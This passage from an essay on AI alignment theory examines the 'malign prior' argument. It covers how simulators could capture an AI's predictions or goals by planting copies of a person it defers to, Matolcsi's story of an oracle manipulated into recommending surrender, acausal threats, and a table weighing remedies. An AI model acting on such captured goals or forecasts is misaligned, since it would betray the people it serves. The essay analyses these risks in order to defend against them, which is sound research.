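Soares conceded the point while the two were settling the terms of a bet on it. A commenter, dxu, was not persuaded. dxu argued that under Solomonoff's method, a program that finds a simulated AI has to find the simulators' branch and then the simulation inside it. The simulators also live later, when there are more branches to choose between, and they can run only a tiny fraction of the histories they can imagine. An ideal reasoner could check its exact observations against every history, and would probably find that they matched a real one and no simulated one. dxu wasn't sure how far this applies to an AI that can't make such fine comparisons.

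Both sides have a point, because under description length the value of a copy depends on where it is. Take a universe with 2⁸⁰ planets, each of which takes 80 bits to pick out. If an attacker puts a copy of Ana's room on each of a trillion ordinary planets, together they have about a trillion times the weight of the room on Earth. If it runs all trillion copies in one building that takes 80 bits to find, picking out a single copy takes about 40 more bits. Each copy then has about a trillionth of the real room's weight, so together they only equal it. (A reply under Wyeth's post likewise denies that running a trillion simulations multiplies a civilization's weight by a trillion.)

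Yudkowsky expected an attacker to need very little computing power. That may be enough to run the copies, but if the AI weighs descriptions, the attacker would also have to spread the copies widely, which requires controlling a large territory rather than a data center.

### The oracle and the farmer

If enough real copies can have the same effect as a short description, the universal prior may never have been essential. Matolcsi argued this in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (November 2024). In his story, people are deciding whether to fight some aliens or give in to their demands, and they ask an honest oracle, an AI that only makes predictions, which choice their president will approve of ten years later.

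Any normal calculation favors war. But the oracle decides that simulations of this moment probably outnumber the real one, and that their makers want to influence oracles. It expects more of those makers to share the aliens' values than humanity's. Makers who share the aliens' values would show the president contented after a surrender and unhappy after a war, so the oracle recommends surrender. A farmer whose planet goes to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate a poor farmer in detail just to fool an oracle. The oracle replies that his point would be valid if he existed outside the one sentence it has heard from him.

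The story doesn't involve program lengths. Its simulator has a large universe and runs many simulations, unlike the simulator in the malign prior argument, which has a simple universe and a conspicuous place to write. Matolcsi thinks weighting by description length becomes relevant only if the universe is infinite, because then nobody can count the copies without some such rule. He also says this probably won't matter in the near future, since there are more ordinary reasons not to trust an oracle.

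### A wrong forecast and a wrong Ana

On this view, planted Anas and Christiano's captors are the same kind of threat. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* page, last updated in February 2026, lists Matolcsi's post among the variations on Christiano's argument. Someone could reasonably conclude that planted simulations are a special case of malign priors, not a separate problem.

But the oracle goes wrong by making a false forecast, while an AI that follows a planted Ana can go wrong without making one. If its simulators never interfere with anything, the real and planted hypotheses predict the same future observations and differ only on whether the valley should hold forest or computers. Kosoy's story of the chalk circle has an ending for each kind of error. In one, the summoned being serves the simulators because it mistakes them for its summoners. In the other, it expects them to alter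 the world it sees.

A defender of the special-case view can point out that the belief "my Ana is planted" gets its weight from the same prior as any other belief, and a prior that gave it less weight would help. But designers can also protect a goal by changing what it refers to, which they can't do for a prediction such as a forecast of tomorrow's weather. Bob's AIXI is safe from a planted Ana because its goal refers only to its reward.

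Matolcsi's remedy for the oracle shows the difference. He thinks people were wrong to ask for probabilities, because they cared about how much each decision mattered. A choice about the real border affects large parts of the universe, while one in a small simulation affects very little, so they should mostly act as though they were not in a simulation.

This seems to work well in the valley example. The AI is 90% sure that its Ana is planted, but suppose its actions on Earth matter 1,000 times as much as its actions in a simulation. The forest then scores 800 (0.1 × 8 × 1,000) and the computers score 209 (0.1 × 2 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 10), so the forest stays.

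The weak point is the figure of 1,000. The AI needs a goal before it can judge how much anything matters, and it gets that goal from Ana. A planted Ana might declare that the simulators' universe is vastly larger than ours and that pleasing them matters more than anything on Earth. QACI prevents such claims by limiting every score to between 0 and 1, but this limit also removes the real Ana's advantage here. Weighing by stakes can therefore protect an AI whose values are already fixed, but it does much less for one still working out whose values to adopt.

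### What later data can catch

Another advantage of forecasts is that they can be checked against later observations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the guarantee that Solomonoff's method becomes accurate after enough observations from a computable source. A reviewer of the malign prior argument concluded that captors must lose their influence in the long run, because any program that keeps deviating from the truth keeps losing weight.

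Accuracy in the long run may come too late. The honest program in the earlier table is 450 bits long, which limits the predictor's total loss to 450 bits. Being 99.9% confident of a wrong answer adds about 10 bits of loss, so the predictor can make at most 45 such mistakes. So few mistakes would be excellent for a weather service, but as a commenter under Wyeth's post objected, a program with goals can save its false predictions for the decisions that matter most.

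The guarantee also fails if the predictor's output affects what happens next, as it does when an AI acts on its predictions, because the source of the data then includes the uncomputable predictor itself. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* finds that AIXI doesn't explore enough to correct a bad prior, so the bias can last indefinitely. More exploration would reduce the problem. An AI might be able to experiment with greenhouse heating, but it can't hand over control of the future as an experiment and then take it back.

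So the two cases differ less than they first appear to, but one difference remains. Captors who corrupt a forecast risk exposure every time the actual outcome becomes known. Nobody runs Ana's deliberation, so there is no actual outcome to check an estimate against, and a wrong estimate can go uncorrected forever.

The designers could run a small part of the deliberation. They could, for example, let the real Ana think for a month and compare her notes with the AI's predictions. This would expose a poor model of her, and captors would have to reproduce the month's notes too. But a planted Ana who thought exactly like the real one for that month would still pass.

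*Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) extends the idea with a variation on CEV in which people and the AI work together to keep improving the AI's reasoning. The AI would adopt its expected later beliefs only if it expected to reach them by legitimate means. Conclusions reached by manipulating people or seizing control of their feedback wouldn't count. People would actually carry out this deliberation instead of leaving it hypothetical, and mistakes would have a chance to surface. But they would be working with the AI whose influence they had to resist, whereas Ana finishes deliberating in her sealed room before the AI can reach her.

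### When the copies are real

Even an excellent prior might not protect Ana. Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff induction* that a prior expresses assumptions nobody can justify absolutely, so no prior is universal. Designers who want a better one still have to decide what to assume. They could correct the mistake that persuaded Wyeth, perhaps by building in the fact that a predictor has to run on a computer. The AI could then explain why it exists without supposing that it has captors.

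Yudkowsky told Christiano that removing false beliefs wouldn't be enough, because this correction wouldn't remove a trillion real copies scattered across a trillion planets.

The best reply is Wyeth's earlier view that a correct belief is not an attack. This fairly describes the AI's reasoning, but the AI on Earth still follows the wrong Ana, and the people who depend on it lose their forest.

An AI and the people it governs may not have the same evidence about whether they are in a simulation. The farmer in Matolcsi's story has good reason to think he is real, because simulators who want to influence an oracle don't need to simulate him. The oracle can't use that reasoning, because it can't tell whether the farmer exists. Ana's neighbours could likewise be right to trust that they live on Earth, while the AI that governs their valley is right to doubt it given its own evidence.

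Another reply is that attackers would have no reason to build the copies if the AI refused to do what they want. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that an agent could refuse in this way, since simulators would only try to enter its prior if it gave in. Another commenter objected that an agent needs beliefs before it can identify a threat, and that malign hypotheses feel like ordinary beliefs to the agent.

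The objection is especially strong for a planted Ana. An AI that takes her for the real one sees its own goal rather than a demand it could refuse. To benefit from stubbornness, it would need a rule from the start, such as ignoring any Ana that someone created to influence it. It would then have to recognize such an Ana, which was the difficulty Kosoy's filter ran into.

### Threats without a prior

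None of the repairs to the AI's prior would stop a distant mind from threatening the real Ana. That mind doesn't need planted copies, and it may not need simulations if it can reason about her using the kind of proofs *Acausal normalcy* describes.

One could object that Ana has never observed a distant superintelligence, so her beliefs about which ones exist must come from a prior of her own. If that prior favors simple universes too strongly, she may fear the wrong agents. A commenter under Wyeth's post described the malign prior as a bad acausal trade. The captors offer the AI a small share of their universe in return for all of ours, and it accepts because its prior exaggerates how much their universe matters. The commenter added that an AI that ignores acausal effects can still fall for the offer. Such an AI would comply out of ordinary self-interest if it believed that 99.9% of its copies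 were in simulations that reward obedience.

A bad prior can make threats and bribes more effective, but they can work without one. If Ana's beliefs about distant minds became perfectly accurate, the captors' bad bargain would no longer tempt her. But a real extorter could still threaten her, and she would know exactly what it wanted. More accurate beliefs help an AI find the right Ana, but can also make her easier to threaten.

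A commenter under *Legitimate Deliberation* described a problem closer to Ana's, suggesting that logical reasoning can be malign in the same way as a prior. A mind that thinks carefully enough may work out what a hostile agent would say to persuade it, or decide that its own conclusion is inevitable before reaching it. The commenter proposed letting one part of an AI explore such ideas while keeping them away from the parts they might influence. Ana could try something similar in a deliberation made up of separate weeks. One Ana would study distant minds and pass on only a short policy, so that the others never learned the details of a threat. But the Ana who wrote the policy would have seen those details, and the others would have to trust her.

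The table compares five remedies against the three routes open to an outside agent.

| Remedy | Copying and predicting the deliberation | Threats and bribes | Planted simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better prior for the AI | No help. The agent learns about Ana on its own machines, whatever the AI believes. | Almost no help. The AI may estimate her verdict correctly after she has given in. | Helps if captors have an unfair advantage in description length, but not if enough real copies exist. |
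| Feedback from later data | No help. Copying leaves no trace on Earth. | No help. Punishments and rewards happen too far away for anyone to check. | Catches simulations that differ from Earth before the AI acts, but not ones that match until then. |
| Unique marks, such as a blob | Help a little. A long random record makes the right Ana harder to find by guesswork, but not for an agent that can read it. | No help. The threat reaches the correct Ana. | Rule out accidental matches, but not deliberate copies. |
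| Dating the deliberation before launch | No help. A distant agent can simulate an earlier week just as well. | Stops the designers' AI from pressuring Ana directly, but not distant agents. | Helps against forgeries made later on Earth, but a forger elsewhere can copy the dates too. |
| Refusing threats | Reduces what an agent can gain from predicting Ana, but doesn't stop it from copying her. | Helps most here, if Ana is firm and the agent predicts her correctly. Very cheap threats may still pay. | Could remove the motive to build copies, but an AI that mistakes a planted Ana for the real one sees nothing to refuse. |
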